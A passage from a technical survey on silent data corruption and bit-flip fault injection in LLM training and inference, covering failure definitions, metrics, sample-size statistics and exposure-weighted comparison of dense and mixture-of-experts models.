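The harm depended strongly on how often the fault recurred. For one sensitive kernel and bit, the average loss after 1,000 steps was 7.38 with faults at every step, 4.77 with faults at one step in ten, and 4.33 at one in a hundred. At one in a thousand it was 4.30, the same as without faults. In runs of 10,000 steps, with faults starting about once every 100 steps and lasting one to five steps, the 60-million-parameter model finished at a loss of 3.61 instead of 3.50. Clean runs had reached 3.61 about 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. These runs used the two most damaging kernels, so this figure is close to a worst case. Recomputing a step whenever the updates jumped suspiciously brought the loss back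 to normal and added about 1% to the running time.

### Permanent and intermittent defects

A permanent defect, such as a wire stuck at 1, stays in the chip. An intermittent one is also physical but produces errors only with certain inputs, temperatures or voltages. Tyagi and colleagues studied both in *LLM-PRISM*, using their simulated H100 error patterns. They kept only the patterns that escaped the chip's own error detection and replayed them in 7,664 training runs, each of which trained a GPT-2 model of 124 or 355 million parameters from scratch on 16 GPUs.

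Their fault model has seven settings. Three describe the defect, so they stay fixed for the whole run: the faulty GPU, the step at which the defect appears, and the probability $r$ that it acts at a given step. The other four depend on what the faulty circuit is computing, so they change each time the fault acts: the layer, the type of tensor (layer output, input gradient or weight gradient), the affected tile of that tensor, and the bits that flip. Setting $r=1$ gives a permanent fault that acts at every step.

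The final perplexity was indistinguishable from a clean run's up to $r=0.01$. Damage appeared at $r=0.05$ and above, and it varied widely between runs. In FP16 with $r=1$, the median perplexity was 28.58, against 28.54 without faults, but the worst 5% of runs ended at 192 or more. Defects that appeared earlier in training did more harm.

The table shows how the smaller model's runs ended. Repeated clean runs varied by up to 1% in perplexity, so "unchanged" means within 1%.

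| Format | Unchanged | Changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format and FP16 as the least, but this ranking holds only for runs that didn't crash. FP8 turns most harmful faults into crashes, and the order reverses when formats are ranked by the share of runs that ended unharmed. An operator who can detect a crash and restart may still prefer FP8, since a crash is easier to deal with than a silently worse model. The percentages also depend on which values of $r$ the study included, so they don't give the probability that a run would survive a real defect.

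Faults in weight gradients did little harm, while faults in layer outputs and input gradients did much more. Tyagi and colleagues suggest that averaging over the GPUs dilutes errors in weight gradients but not errors in layer outputs or input gradients. In data-parallel training, however, those errors also reach the weights only through the faulty GPU's weight gradients, which go through the same averaging. A better explanation is that those errors spread, since an error in an input gradient damages the weight gradients of every earlier layer.

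### Training on machines that really are faulty

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied faulty hardware instead of injecting faults. A cloud provider gave them 15 machines that had failed its tests, and they paired each with a healthy machine running exactly the same computation. Healthy machines produced bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference within a pair was a hardware error. In one experiment, they kept errors from accumulating by overwriting the faulty machine's results with the healthy machine's after every attention or MLP module. In another, they overwrote the faulty machine's weights with the healthy machine's after every training step. In a third, they let the errors accumulate.

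In the module test, one of the machines got 2.9% of its attention outputs wrong, while three made no errors. On the machine with the largest errors, the wrong attention outputs were off by an average of 1,120 times the correct value. Yet the error in the full gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's norm, whereas Altenbernd and colleagues' worst injections raised the norm by many orders of magnitude. Real errors also came in bursts, and one machine ran for 450 steps before its first error. Ma and colleagues saw no trend by layer.

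Pretraining losses looked identical on all the machines, although the weights drifted away from those from healthy machines. The drift was similarly fast on most machines, regardless of how often they made errors. Weight distance therefore mainly shows that a run has diverged, and is a poor measure of how bad the fault is. The same caution applies to *LLM-PRISM*, where weights moved away from the clean run even when the loss looked normal.

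Fine-tuning was riskier. On one machine, the loss spiked near the end of training on CosmosQA, a reading test, and the resulting model scored zero. The models from the other machines disagreed with the healthy model on no more than 6.7% of answers, the rate for a second healthy model trained on reshuffled data.

Two studies from ByteDance describe what such defects look like inside the GPU. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs in *SDCs in the Wild*. When they replayed the computation that had raised the alarm, the error recurred every time on some GPUs and about once in 100 million replays on others. Ordinary matrix multiplication was the first kernel to fail on only 17% of the 23 GPUs; other first failures included attention, normalisation and expert-routing kernels. They tested matrix errors by number format on four GPUs. The 16-bit tensor cores, which do most LLM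 arithmetic, were always correct, while the FP32 or FP64 units failed. In the other study, however, Lei and colleagues found a faulty 16-bit matrix unit, whose errors mostly came in groups of four neighbouring numbers at regular intervals.

Lei and colleagues recorded 18 incidents, about one every eight days for a 10,000-GPU cluster, and only three caused a visible failure. Every incident was reproducible on the same GPU, and one was a single flipped memory bit that ECC had missed. None was a transient fault, the kind most injection studies examine. A detector that has to confirm errors by replaying them may be more likely to catch recurring faults, but the result still suggests giving intermittent defects more attention.

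Faults on real hardware are hard to study, though, because monitoring them can change how often they occur. Zheng and colleagues found that adding monitoring code lowered the error rate on two GPUs, and Ma and colleagues also saw fewer errors when they synchronised their machines more often. An injector delivers the same fault regardless of how closely the run is monitored.

### What inference studies can borrow

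All these studies compare faulty runs with ordinary variation, but they use different thresholds. Xia and colleagues use a final loss difference of about 0.0004, the variation between repeats of the same run. Altenbernd and colleagues use 0.006, the variation between random starts. *LLM-PRISM* uses 1% of perplexity, which equals about 0.01 in loss. A fault that raised the final loss by 0.004 would count as lasting harm under Xia and colleagues' threshold and as noise under the other two. This may be one reason why forward faults look important in *TrainSDC* and nearly harmless in Altenbernd and colleagues' study.

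Inference studies could use both kinds of yardstick. Repeating the golden run on the same server, with its usual batching, shows how much the output varies without a fault. If greedy decoding gives identical text every time, any changed token is an effect of the fault, even if the change is trivial. Repeating the run with the worked examples in the prompt reordered shows how much the score varies for reasons that aren't failures. Studies should report the number of clean runs, because the largest difference between them tends to grow as more are added.

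Immediate and lasting harm also need separate measurements. An experimenter can record how far the next-token scores move at the faulty step, and then whether the finished answer is wrong. For faults in weights or shared cache blocks, the experimenter should also run further requests before restoring the model.

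## What should be measured, and how many injections are enough?

Training studies can measure harm by the loss, but inference studies have no common scale. The same faulty outputs can look harmless or alarming depending on what the experimenter counts as a failure. In Sun and colleagues' router test, for example, at least one token changed in more than a third of the runs, but the quality scores barely fell.

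### What counts as a failure?

In an invented example, a model must work out Mia's change when she buys 4 pens at 3 euros each with a 20-euro note. In the golden run it writes "4 pens cost 12 euros, and 20 − 12 = 8. The answer is 8." After a fault it writes "Four pens cost 12 euros, so Mia gets 20 − 12 = 8. The answer is 8." Chai and colleagues would record silent data corruption (SDC) because their definition covers any changed token, while Sun and colleagues would record a masked fault because the final answer matches the reference.

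The table runs both definitions over the other possible cases, including those where the model gets the problem wrong without a fault.

| Golden run | Faulty run | Any changed token | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (right) | same text | masked | masked |
| 8 (right) | new wording, answer 8 | SDC | masked |
| 8 (right) | answer 32 | SDC | SDC |
| 32 (wrong) | same text | masked | SDC |
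| 32 (wrong) | answer 8 | SDC | masked |

The fourth row can badly distort a result. In tests by Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-7B got 47% of GSM8K problems wrong with no fault injected. If every wrong answer counted as an SDC, a campaign of harmless faults on that model would yield an SDC rate of 47%.

Comparing the final answers of the faulty and golden runs avoids this, and only the third and fifth rows then count as SDCs. Studies of image classifiers differ in the same way. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) counts a fault as a failure if it changes the predicted class, while *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, 2023) counts it if the prediction is wrong.

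The changed-token rate also tends to rise with the length of the answer, because each additional token is another chance for the text to diverge. It is a good measure of whether a fault reached the output, but a poor measure of harm. Saving the full text of every run lets an experimenter compute all three rates later without more GPU time.

### Accuracy, perplexity and text overlap

Accuracy changes only when a right answer becomes wrong or a wrong answer becomes right. If a fault lowers the probability of the right option from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy stays the same, but the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) rises from 0.11 to 0.51. *BitFlipScope* reports both for this reason, with accuracy as the coarse measure and loss as the fine one.

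Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over the $T$ tokens of a fixed text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. It has no upper limit, so it can change far more than accuracy does. Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, a study from the chip maker AMD, flipped one chosen bit in 1% of a tensor's FP16 numbers. With bit 12, Llama-3 8B's perplexity rose from 6.64 to 98.6, or 14.8 times. The same flip cost ViT-L/16, an image classifier, about 7 points of accuracy, and cost BERT 1.4 points on a test of whether film reviews are positive. These figures don't show that Llama is the most fragile of the three, because nobody knows how many points of accuracy a 14.8-fold rise in perplexity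 is worth.

Mubarik and colleagues set a separate limit for each metric rather than comparing percentage changes across metrics. They call a bit safe if flipping it raises perplexity by no more than 1% in text generators, or lowers accuracy by no more than one point in classifiers. By this test, the language models tolerated flips in 9 or 10 low-order bits of FP16, and the image classifiers in 10 to 14. Some of that gap could come from the limits themselves, because a 1% rise in perplexity is only a 0.01 rise in average loss, which may be a much stricter limit than a one-point fall in accuracy, or 50 extra mistakes in 5,000 images.

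Perplexity also doesn't capture all the harm a fault does to generated text. It is measured on existing text, so the model's wrong predictions never become its next input, as they would during generation.

For translations and summaries, most studies measure overlap with a reference text. BLEU compares short sequences of words, and ROUGE-1 compares single words. Overlap scores detect gibberish reliably, but they can rank a false summary above a true one. Suppose the reference summary is "the company lost 40 million dollars in 2023". A faulty run that writes "made" instead of "lost" shares seven of the eight words and scores 0.88 on ROUGE-1, while the correct paraphrase "its 2023 deficit was 40 million dollars" scores 0.53.

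Results therefore differ between tasks partly because the tasks are scored with different metrics. Chai and colleagues measured the steepest declines on WikiText-2 and XSum, the only two of their six tasks scored by perplexity or ROUGE-1 instead of accuracy.

### Normalised performance and models near chance

Sun and colleagues make different metrics easier to combine by dividing the score under faults by the fault-free score. A model that falls from 80% to 76% has a normalised performance of 0.95. This corrects for the starting score but not for guessing. Random guessing gets about 50% on two-option questions, so a model that starts at 55% can hardly fall below 0.91 unless the fault also makes its answers unreadable.

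Huang and colleagues had this problem with two multilingual tests. In XCOPA, the model picks the more likely of two causes or effects, and some of the questions are in languages such as Estonian and Haitian Creole. MMMLU is a translated version of the MMLU exam questions. The table gives the average loss across their three models from one computation fault at the first-token stage, measured in three ways. It also includes ARC and WinoGrande, a two-option English test, for comparison.

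| Task | Fault-free score | Score from guessing | Loss in points | Loss as share of score | Loss as share of margin over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 76.31% | 25% | 2.90 | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| WinoGrande | 62.84% | 50% | 2.49 | 4.0% | 19% |
| MMMLU | 43.63% | 25% | 0.49 | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| XCOPA | 55.72% | 50% | 1.35 | 2.4% | 24% |

XCOPA looks robust when the drop is measured in points, but it is the worst of the four in the last column. Neither figure is very reliable, because the models scored only 5.7 points above chance and a small random error changes the ratio a lot. Huang and colleagues conclude that resilience results mean little unless the model already does the task well. This conclusion explains XCOPA better than MMMLU, where the models scored almost 19 points above chance and still lost very little.

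The fifth column also shows that all seven English multiple-choice tasks lost between 3.1% and 5.1% of their fault-free score, whether the questions had two options or four. This pattern fits better with about one fault in 25 making the answer unreadable, which scores zero however many options there are, than with faults turning answers into guesses. If the answers had become guesses, the two-option tasks should have lost a smaller share.

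### Four kinds of wrong answer

A single failure rate also hides what the wrong answers look like. Wen and colleagues used LLMEI to corrupt weights while models worked on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They tested three models that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 reasoning model on the mathematics, and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from three families on the code. They ran each setting ten times, and sorted the corrupted answers into four types:

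- Token corruption produces meaningless or endlessly repeated tokens.
- Language drift produces grammatical text that switches language, for example from English to Chinese.
- Logical corruption produces fluent text with contradictions, wrong derivations or circular reasoning.
- Premature termination stops the answer before the reasoning is complete.

On AIME, logical corruption dominated at the lowest bit error rates (BERs), language drift and premature termination appeared at intermediate rates, and token corruption dominated at high rates. LiveCodeBench had almost no middle stage. Logical corruption dominated up to a BER of $10^{-9}$, and above that every corrupted answer was a case of token corruption.

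Wen and colleagues attribute the sharper change to the strict syntax of code. Strict syntax explains why a slightly damaged program fails its tests, but not why the model starts to write meaningless tokens. The number of flips is a simpler explanation for the collapse. In a model with 7 billion weights, a BER of $10^{-8}$ flips about 70 top exponent bits, which would probably ruin the model's output on any task. The experiment also used a different model for each task, so it can't separate the effect of the task from that of the model.

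At the low end of the scale, with a BER of $10^{-12}$, most runs contain no flip, so most wrong answers must be the model's ordinary mistakes. In mathematics, such mistakes look just like logical corruption. The claim that a few flips mainly damage reasoning is therefore weakly supported, unless the researchers removed problems that the model also gets wrong without faults, which they don't mention doing. Sorting the golden run's wrong answers into the same four types would give the baseline to subtract.

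They also corrupted one component at a time on the mathematics problems. Attention and the MLP degraded first, going from logical corruption to token corruption at BERs between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-8}$. The output layer (lm_head) degraded more gradually, with a mix of language drift and premature termination at $10^{-7}$. At that rate, faults in the input embedding still mostly caused logical corruption or language drift.

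The MLP holds over 60% of the weights in these models and receives the most flips at equal BER, so its early collapse may be due to its size. The comparison between lm_head and the embedding is fairer because the two matrices have the same shape. Wen and colleagues suggest that the embedding is robust because it doesn't change after training and acts only once, when the model encodes the input. All the weights are fixed after training, so only the second reason could explain why the embedding is more robust than the rest.

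### The sample-size formula

A campaign can test only a tiny fraction of the possible faults, so its failure rate is an estimate. *Statistical Fault Injection* (Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues, 2009) introduced the usual way of deciding how many faults to inject. If there are $N$ possible faults, the expected failure rate is $p$ and the acceptable error is $e$, the number of runs is

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

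where $t$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. When $N$ is in the billions, this is almost exactly

$$n = \frac{t^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

so the size of the model drops out. A model with 70 billion weights needs no more runs than one with 7 billion. The worst case is $p = 0.5$, and experimenters use it when they have no idea of the failure rate.

| Failure rate | Acceptable error (points) | Runs at 95% confidence |
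|---|---|---|
| unknown (worst case) | ±1 | 9,604 |
| 2% | ±0.2 | about 18,800 |
| 0.1% | ±0.01 | about 384,000 |

An error of ±1 percentage point is useless if the true rate is 0.5%. For the same relative precision, a failure half as common needs about twice as many runs. The approximation behind the formula also becomes unreliable when a campaign records few failures, so exact binomial intervals, which Mubarik and colleagues use for classification accuracy, are safer in that case.

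Chai and colleagues ran 500 injections per bit position, enough to show that bit 30 matters but not to measure how much. They report a ratio of 95.8 between bit 30 and the low-order bits in Llama 3.2. If that figure comes from a single model, it implies only about five SDCs in 2,000 low-order runs, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 40 to 300.

#### One sample for each comparison

The formula gives the number of runs needed to estimate one overall rate, which can be too few to compare layers. Ruospo and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20, a small image classifier. They injected all 17 million possible stuck-bit faults, which took about 37 days, and compared the true rates with estimates from smaller samples. For a margin of ±1 point at 99% confidence, the formula gives 16,625 faults for the whole network. Only 27 of those fall in the first layer, where the worst-case error is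 about 25 points. Averaged over the layers, the error margin was 1.57 points, above the 1-point target.

They recommend applying the formula separately to every group the study will compare. An LLM with 32 blocks, seven matrices per block and 16 bit positions has 3,584 groups. At 9,604 runs per group, the study would need about 34 million runs, which would take about 12,700 GPU hours at the speed of Sun and colleagues' campaign. Deciding beforehand which few comparisons matter reduces the number of runs needed.

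#### Spending the runs where they count

Stratified sampling requires fewer injections because it puts more of them where the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a flip of the top exponent bit causes a failure 30% of the time and a flip of any other bit 0.1% of the time. The overall failure rate for a random flip in a 16-bit number is about 2%. Estimating that rate to within ±0.2 percentage points takes about 18,500 random flips, but only about 3,300 if half of them target the top exponent bit.

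The experimenter then has to undo the imbalance. The plain average of those 3,300 runs would be about 15%, so each group's failure rate $\hat p_k$ needs a weight $W_k$, equal to the group's share of all possible faults:

$$\hat p = \sum_k W_k\,\hat p_k$$

Bires and colleagues group values as well as bits, because flipping the same bit can enlarge one number and shrink another. For each layer and bit position, a regression tree divides the values into ranges in which the flip has a similar numerical effect. The method assigns more runs to ranges that are common and hard to predict. On ResNet8, a small classifier, it needed 34,934 activation faults, compared with 740,354 for an earlier statistical method, and the campaign took 28 minutes instead of more than seven hours. Its estimates were also closer to those of an exhaustive campaign. The largest saving, 72-fold, was on a vision transformer,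 where the estimates could not be checked against an exhaustive campaign.

The experiments covered only FP32 image classifiers. The idea should carry over to LLMs because the exponent rule is the same. However, predicting severity from the size of the numerical change would miss faults such as a modest error in an attention score.

### More faults or more questions?

The sample-size formula treats every run as independent. Runs on the same question aren't, because an easy question tends to survive most faults and a hard one may fail without any. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score over $n$ questions, each run $K$ times, into two parts:

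$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\text{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a question's average score and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs on that question. In a fault campaign with greedy decoding, the runs differ only in the fault. Using more fault seeds reduces the second term but does not change the first.

With 50 questions and 85% accuracy, the standard error from the questions alone is $\sqrt{0.85\times0.15/50}$, or about 5 points. GoldenTransformer has this limitation because it tests 30 seeds on only 50 film reviews. Treating its 1,500 runs per setting as independent would give a standard error of 0.9 points, which is about five times too small.

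Pairing removes most of the problem. The experimenter subtracts the golden run's score from the faulty run's score on each question, so a question the model gets wrong in both runs contributes zero. Suppose a model gets 85% of questions right and a random fault turns a right answer wrong 2.5% of the time on average, for a true loss of 2.1 points. The table gives the standard error in points. In the last column, one in ten of the questions the model normally gets right is fragile and the rest never fail.

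| Design | Score under faults | Paired loss, questions equally fragile | Paired loss, few fragile questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, 1 fault each | 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 questions, 30 faults each | 4.9–5.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1,500 questions, 1 fault each | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Pairing cancels differences in difficulty between questions, but differences in fragility remain and can only be averaged out by using more questions. For a fixed number of runs, it is therefore usually better to use more questions with fewer faults each. The exception is a study of why particular questions fail, which needs many faults per question.

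*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a similar example for comparing two models on HumanEval's 164 problems. Pairing and repeated runs reduce the difference needed for significance from about 11 points to between 2 and 4.

For right-or-wrong answers, McNemar's test compares two runs by counting only the questions that just one of them answers correctly. In Mubarik and colleagues' experiment, flipping bit 13 lowered BERT's score from 92.43% to 90.94%, a net loss of 13 correct answers out of 872. Chance would produce such a result about twice in 10,000 tries if the fault spoiled 13 answers and repaired none, but about one time in ten if it spoiled 33 and repaired 20. Both cases give the same two accuracies, so studies should publish the number of answers spoiled and the number repaired.

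Repeated runs on one question also have to be analyzed as a group. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The same correction works for repeated faults on one question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles several paraphrases of one question in the standard way, by resampling whole questions instead of single responses. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for this kind of analysis.

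### Which matrix receives the fault?

Even a large sample gives the wrong average if it draws faults in the wrong proportions. Sun and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both choose a layer or submodule before a position within it. If each choice is uniform, small matrices receive far more faults than their number of weights warrants. The table shows the effect for the seven matrices in a Llama-3-8B block, which together hold 218 million weights.

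| Projection | Size | Share of weights | Share of faults, matrices drawn evenly | Weight to apply to each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 7.7% | 14.3% | 0.54 |
| Key | 4,096 × 1,024 | 1.9% | 14.3% | 0.13 |
| Value | 4,096 × 1,024 | 1.9% | 14.3% | 0.13 |
| Attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 7.7% | 14.3% | 0.54 |
| Gate, up and down (each) | 4,096 × 14,336 | 26.9% | 14.3% | 1.88 |

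If a study injects faults into each matrix equally often, a key weight is about seven times as likely to receive a fault as it would be in a random memory error. Suppose faults in the down projection cause failures 4% of the time and faults elsewhere 1%. The study's average failure rate would be 1.4%, but the rate for faults in randomly chosen weights would be 1.8%. Readers can correct for this if the study reports the number of runs and failures for each matrix.

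Computation faults need different sampling weights. The down projection accounts for 26.9% of the block's multiplications, because each of its 4,096 output numbers is a sum of 14,336 products. If errors arise in the multipliers at a constant rate per operation, it should receive the same share of the faults. Drawing uniformly from the block's 43,008 output numbers would give it only 9.5%.

### What zero failures can show

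Correct weights still don't help with faults so rare that the campaign never draws them. If a fraction $p$ of all possible faults cause a failure, the chance that $n$ random runs contain none of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so zero failures in $n$ runs means, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For 10,000 runs the limit is 0.03%. That sounds small, but a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, and 0.03% of them is about 34 million. Even 13 million runs without a failure would leave room for roughly 26,000 dangerous bits.

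The limit applies only to the questions and the definition of failure used in the campaign. If ten thousand faults cause no failures on 50 questions, that is only weak evidence that faults would be harmless on other questions. The faults may also have changed thousands of tokens without making any answer wrong.

Random injection is an impractical way to find one particular weight, such as the super weight in the original Llama-7B. A 95% chance of hitting it at least once would require about 20 billion injections, which would take more than 800 years on one GPU at Sun and colleagues' speed.

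## How can results from different architectures be compared?

The main studies disagree on four basic questions, and in each case their designs differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. A large sample makes a study's numbers precise without making them comparable with another study's.

| Question | Findings | Differences in design |
|---|---|---|
| Which blocks are weakest? | Early ones (Xie and colleagues), the last three or four (Huang and colleagues), or scattered ones (Chai and colleagues) | Whole prompts or one token; integer results, FP16 activations or GPU registers |
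| Does a larger model survive a fault more often? | No clear effect (Sun and colleagues), or fewer failed runs but mixed results by task (Chai and colleagues) | Tensors or instructions; wrong answers or mostly crashes; lm_head left out or included |
| Do experts help? | Yes, against weight faults (Huang and colleagues), or only when the model writes longer text (Sun and colleagues) | One flip or two; different expert models; answers generated or options scored |
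| Do query and key faults matter? | Little (Xie and colleagues), or they leave some of the most lasting damage (Xia and colleagues) | Inference or training; errors capped at INT8 or uncapped |

The disagreement about experts is the only one close to a contradiction, because both studies put faults in weights and used ARC. The studies behind the other disagreements differ more in method. In the query and key row, for example, one study measured answers while the faults were present, and the other measured training loss up to hundreds of steps later.

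Leaving out a component can also hide an effect of model size. The output layer, lm_head, was the most vulnerable component Chai and colleagues measured, and it makes up a smaller share of the weights in larger models. Calculated from their table of model dimensions, that share falls from 31% to 8% between the two GPT-2 models, from 21% to 12% in Llama 3.2 and from 26% to 18% in Qwen3. A fault at a random place in the arithmetic is therefore less likely to hit lm_head in the larger model. Sun and colleagues never injected faults there, so they couldn't have seen this effect. However, the effect would mainly reduce silent errors, and most of the failures Chai and colleagues counted were crashes.

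### Failures per fault and failures per unit of work

Most results in this literature are rates per fault, such as the points of accuracy a model loses when a run contains one. An operator needs to know how many failures to expect in a given amount of work, such as a million answers. For memory faults, that number is

$$E = \lambda \times B \times T \times p$$

where $\lambda$ is the fault rate per bit per hour, $B$ is the number of bits at risk, $T$ is the number of hours they are at risk during the work, and $p$ is the chance that one fault causes a failure. The product $B \times T$ is the exposure. For computation faults, the number of operations replaces $B \times T$, and $\lambda$ is a rate per operation.

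Two models with the same $p$ can have very different values of $E$. If $p$ is the same for all the Qwen2.5 models that Sun and colleagues compared, the 32-billion-parameter model should have about 21 times as many failures from weight faults as the 1.5-billion-parameter model over the same period, because it has about 21 times as many bits.

### A program that looks safer when it does nothing

Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015), in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, argue that rates per fault should not be used to compare programs. Their main example is a program that stores the letters "H" and "i" in memory, reads them back and sends them to a serial port. It runs for eight cycles and uses 16 bits of memory, so a single bit flip can occur at any of $8 \times 16 = 128$ combinations of cycle and bit. Each letter occupies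 8 bits and must stay intact for three cycles, so 48 of the 128 possible flips corrupt the output. The fault coverage, the share of faults that do no harm, is therefore 62.5%.

Adding four instructions that do nothing to the start of the program increases its runtime to 12 cycles and the number of possible flips to 192. The same 48 flips corrupt the output, so coverage rises to 75% although the program is no safer. Excluding faults in data that the program never reads doesn't solve the problem, because the added instructions could instead read the two memory locations and discard the result.

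The mathematics is short. If $w$ is the number of possible flips and $F$ the number that cause a failure, the chance of failure given one flip is $F/w$. The chance that a flip occurs during the run is about $\lambda w$, with $\lambda$ now measured per bit per cycle. Multiplying them gives

$$P(\text{failure}) \approx \frac{F}{w} \times \lambda w = \lambda F$$

The $w$ cancels, so on the same hardware the program with the smaller $F$ is safer, whatever its coverage. An experimenter who samples faults can estimate $F$ by multiplying the measured failure rate by $w$. The derivation assumes that two flips in one run are too rare to matter.

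Schirmeier and colleagues found the same effect in a real test program, SYNC2, after adding checksums and duplicate copies of its data. Coverage rose from 87.07% to 98.76%, but the protected version was more likely to fail. It ran 32 times as long and used nearly twice the memory, so it had 61 times as many possible flips, and $F$ rose almost sixfold. In a second program, where the same protection added almost no running time, $F$ fell by a factor of about 1,600.

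Unused weights would have the same effect in a transformer. If a developer doubled a model's size by adding weights that no calculation reads, the loss per weight fault would halve, but the model would produce just as many wrong answers.

#### How long each value waits

Ignoring the time at risk can also distort results within a single program. Some injectors save work by testing each stored value once, just before the program reads it, because a flip at any earlier moment since the last write would have the same effect. Each test represents that whole interval, so the experimenter has to weight its result by the interval's length. Without these weights, Schirmeier and colleagues would have calculated SYNC2's original coverage as 53.83% instead of 87.07%.

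In an LLM, exposure time matters most for the KV cache. Suppose a model reads a 100-token prompt and writes a 100-token answer. The prompt's entries are at risk for all 100 decode steps, while entries for generated tokens are at risk for about 50 on average. The prompt therefore accounts for about two thirds of the cache's exposure during decoding but only half of the final cache's entries. A campaign that samples positions uniformly from the final cache would underweight the prompt.

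#### Does the argument hold across fault models?

In *Quantitative Cross-Layer Evaluation of Transient-Fault Injection Techniques for Algorithm Comparison*, Schirmeier and Breddemann (2019) tested whether using failure counts also makes results from different injection levels agree. They ran 18 small programs on an Arm Cortex-M0, a simple processor without caches, and injected faults into its logic gates, its flip-flops (circuits that store one bit) and its registers. They treated the gate-level results as correct. At register level, ranking the programs by coverage put 18 of the 153 pairs in the wrong order, while ranking them by failure count misordered only three.

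Part of that improvement is automatic, because a program's running time multiplies its failure rate at every injection level. The programs' running times ranged from about 108,000 to 118 million cycles, and differences that large determine much of the ranking. This is fine for choosing a program, since a longer run is at greater risk, but it makes the improvement weaker evidence that register-level injection measures $p$ correctly. When faults were injected only as a program wrote to a register, even failure counts ranked 22 pairs in the wrong order.

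Schirmeier and Breddemann also warn against comparing failure counts directly across fault models, because each has its own $\lambda$. Their processor has 20,956 gates but only 840 flip-flops, and the gate-level counts were on average 13.7 times the flip-flop counts. Multiplying by exposure makes two transformers comparable under one fault model, but by the same reasoning it doesn't put a rate per corrupted GPU instruction on the same scale as a rate per corrupted weight.

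Mean work to failure is an older measure of the useful work a program completes between failures. Schirmeier and colleagues object that it assumes a constant amount of memory. That assumption would be a serious problem when comparing a dense model with an MoE model, because the two differ mainly in the number of stored weights.

### Working through the Phi comparison

In the ARC test by Huang and colleagues, with weight faults starting in prefill, Phi-3.5-MoE lost 0.66 points per fault, compared with 1.38 for the dense Phi-3.5-mini. But the MoE model has 41.9 billion parameters and the dense one has 3.8 billion, so at the same fault rate per bit the MoE model receives 11 times as many faults. Its expected loss relative to the dense model's is

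$$\frac{0.66 \times 41.9}{1.38 \times 3.8} \approx 5.3$$

The model that loses half as much per fault therefore loses about five times as much over the same period. It would have to lose no more than 0.125 points per fault to do as well as the other model. The other three settings tested give the same result or a stronger one.

| Task and stage where the fault starts | MoE loss ÷ dense loss, per fault | MoE loss ÷ dense loss, same period |
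|---|---|---|
| ARC, prefill | 0.48 | 5.3 |
| ARC, first token | 0.49 | 5.4 |
| BoolQ, prefill | 0.64 | 7.1 |
| BoolQ, first token | 0.89 | 9.8 |

The fault rate cancels out of these ratios, which helps because published rates differ enormously. Schirmeier and colleagues average three studies of transient errors in server memory to get 0.057 errors per billion hours per megabit. At that rate, the weights of Phi-3.5-MoE would have one bit flip about every three years. The Google study by Schroeder and colleagues counted all memory errors, including those from permanent defects. At the lowest rate in that study, the same weights would have about 17 flips an hour before error correction.

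#### Assumptions

The calculation assumes that both models store their weights in 16 bits on equally reliable memory. An 8-bit version of the MoE model would have about half as many bits at risk, and a flip in most of them would do less harm.

It also assumes that faults last equally long in both models. This is reasonable for two servers that reload their weights on the same schedule, because the average number of flips present then depends on the number of bits and not on how fast the model runs. If the operator reloaded the weights after every question, the slower model would be exposed to faults for longer on each question.

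The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the injected faults were a fair sample of the model's bits, because Huang and colleagues choose a submodule before choosing a position within it. Experts hold about 96% of the weights in Phi-3.5-MoE, so choosing evenly among submodules would put far too many faults in attention. Suppose half of the faults hit attention and lower the score by 1.10 points each, and half hit experts and lower it by 0.22. The average loss is still 0.66 points, but weighting by bits reduces it to about 0.26, and the MoE model's expected loss falls from five times the dense model's to about twice.

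#### Sampling error

The paper gives no error bars and doesn't state how many questions it used, but every ARC score in its main results corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,162. For Phi-3.5-mini, 990 answers were right without faults and 974 with weight faults in prefill, a net loss of 16. The paper describes ten injections per question, but averaging over ten would normally produce some fractional counts, so each question seems to have been counted only once.

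If each question counted once for both models, and no fault turned a wrong answer into a right one, the losses are about 16 and 8 answers, and the 95% interval for the ratio of 5.3 is roughly 2 to 12. With ten independent faults per question, the interval would be about 4 to 7. Either way, the MoE model's expected loss is larger. Its advantage per fault is less certain, because with one fault per question the interval for the 0.48 ratio is 0.2 to 1.1, which includes 1, or no advantage. The MoE scores don't fit a total of 1,162, so that model may have had a different sample.

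#### Which model would an operator prefer?

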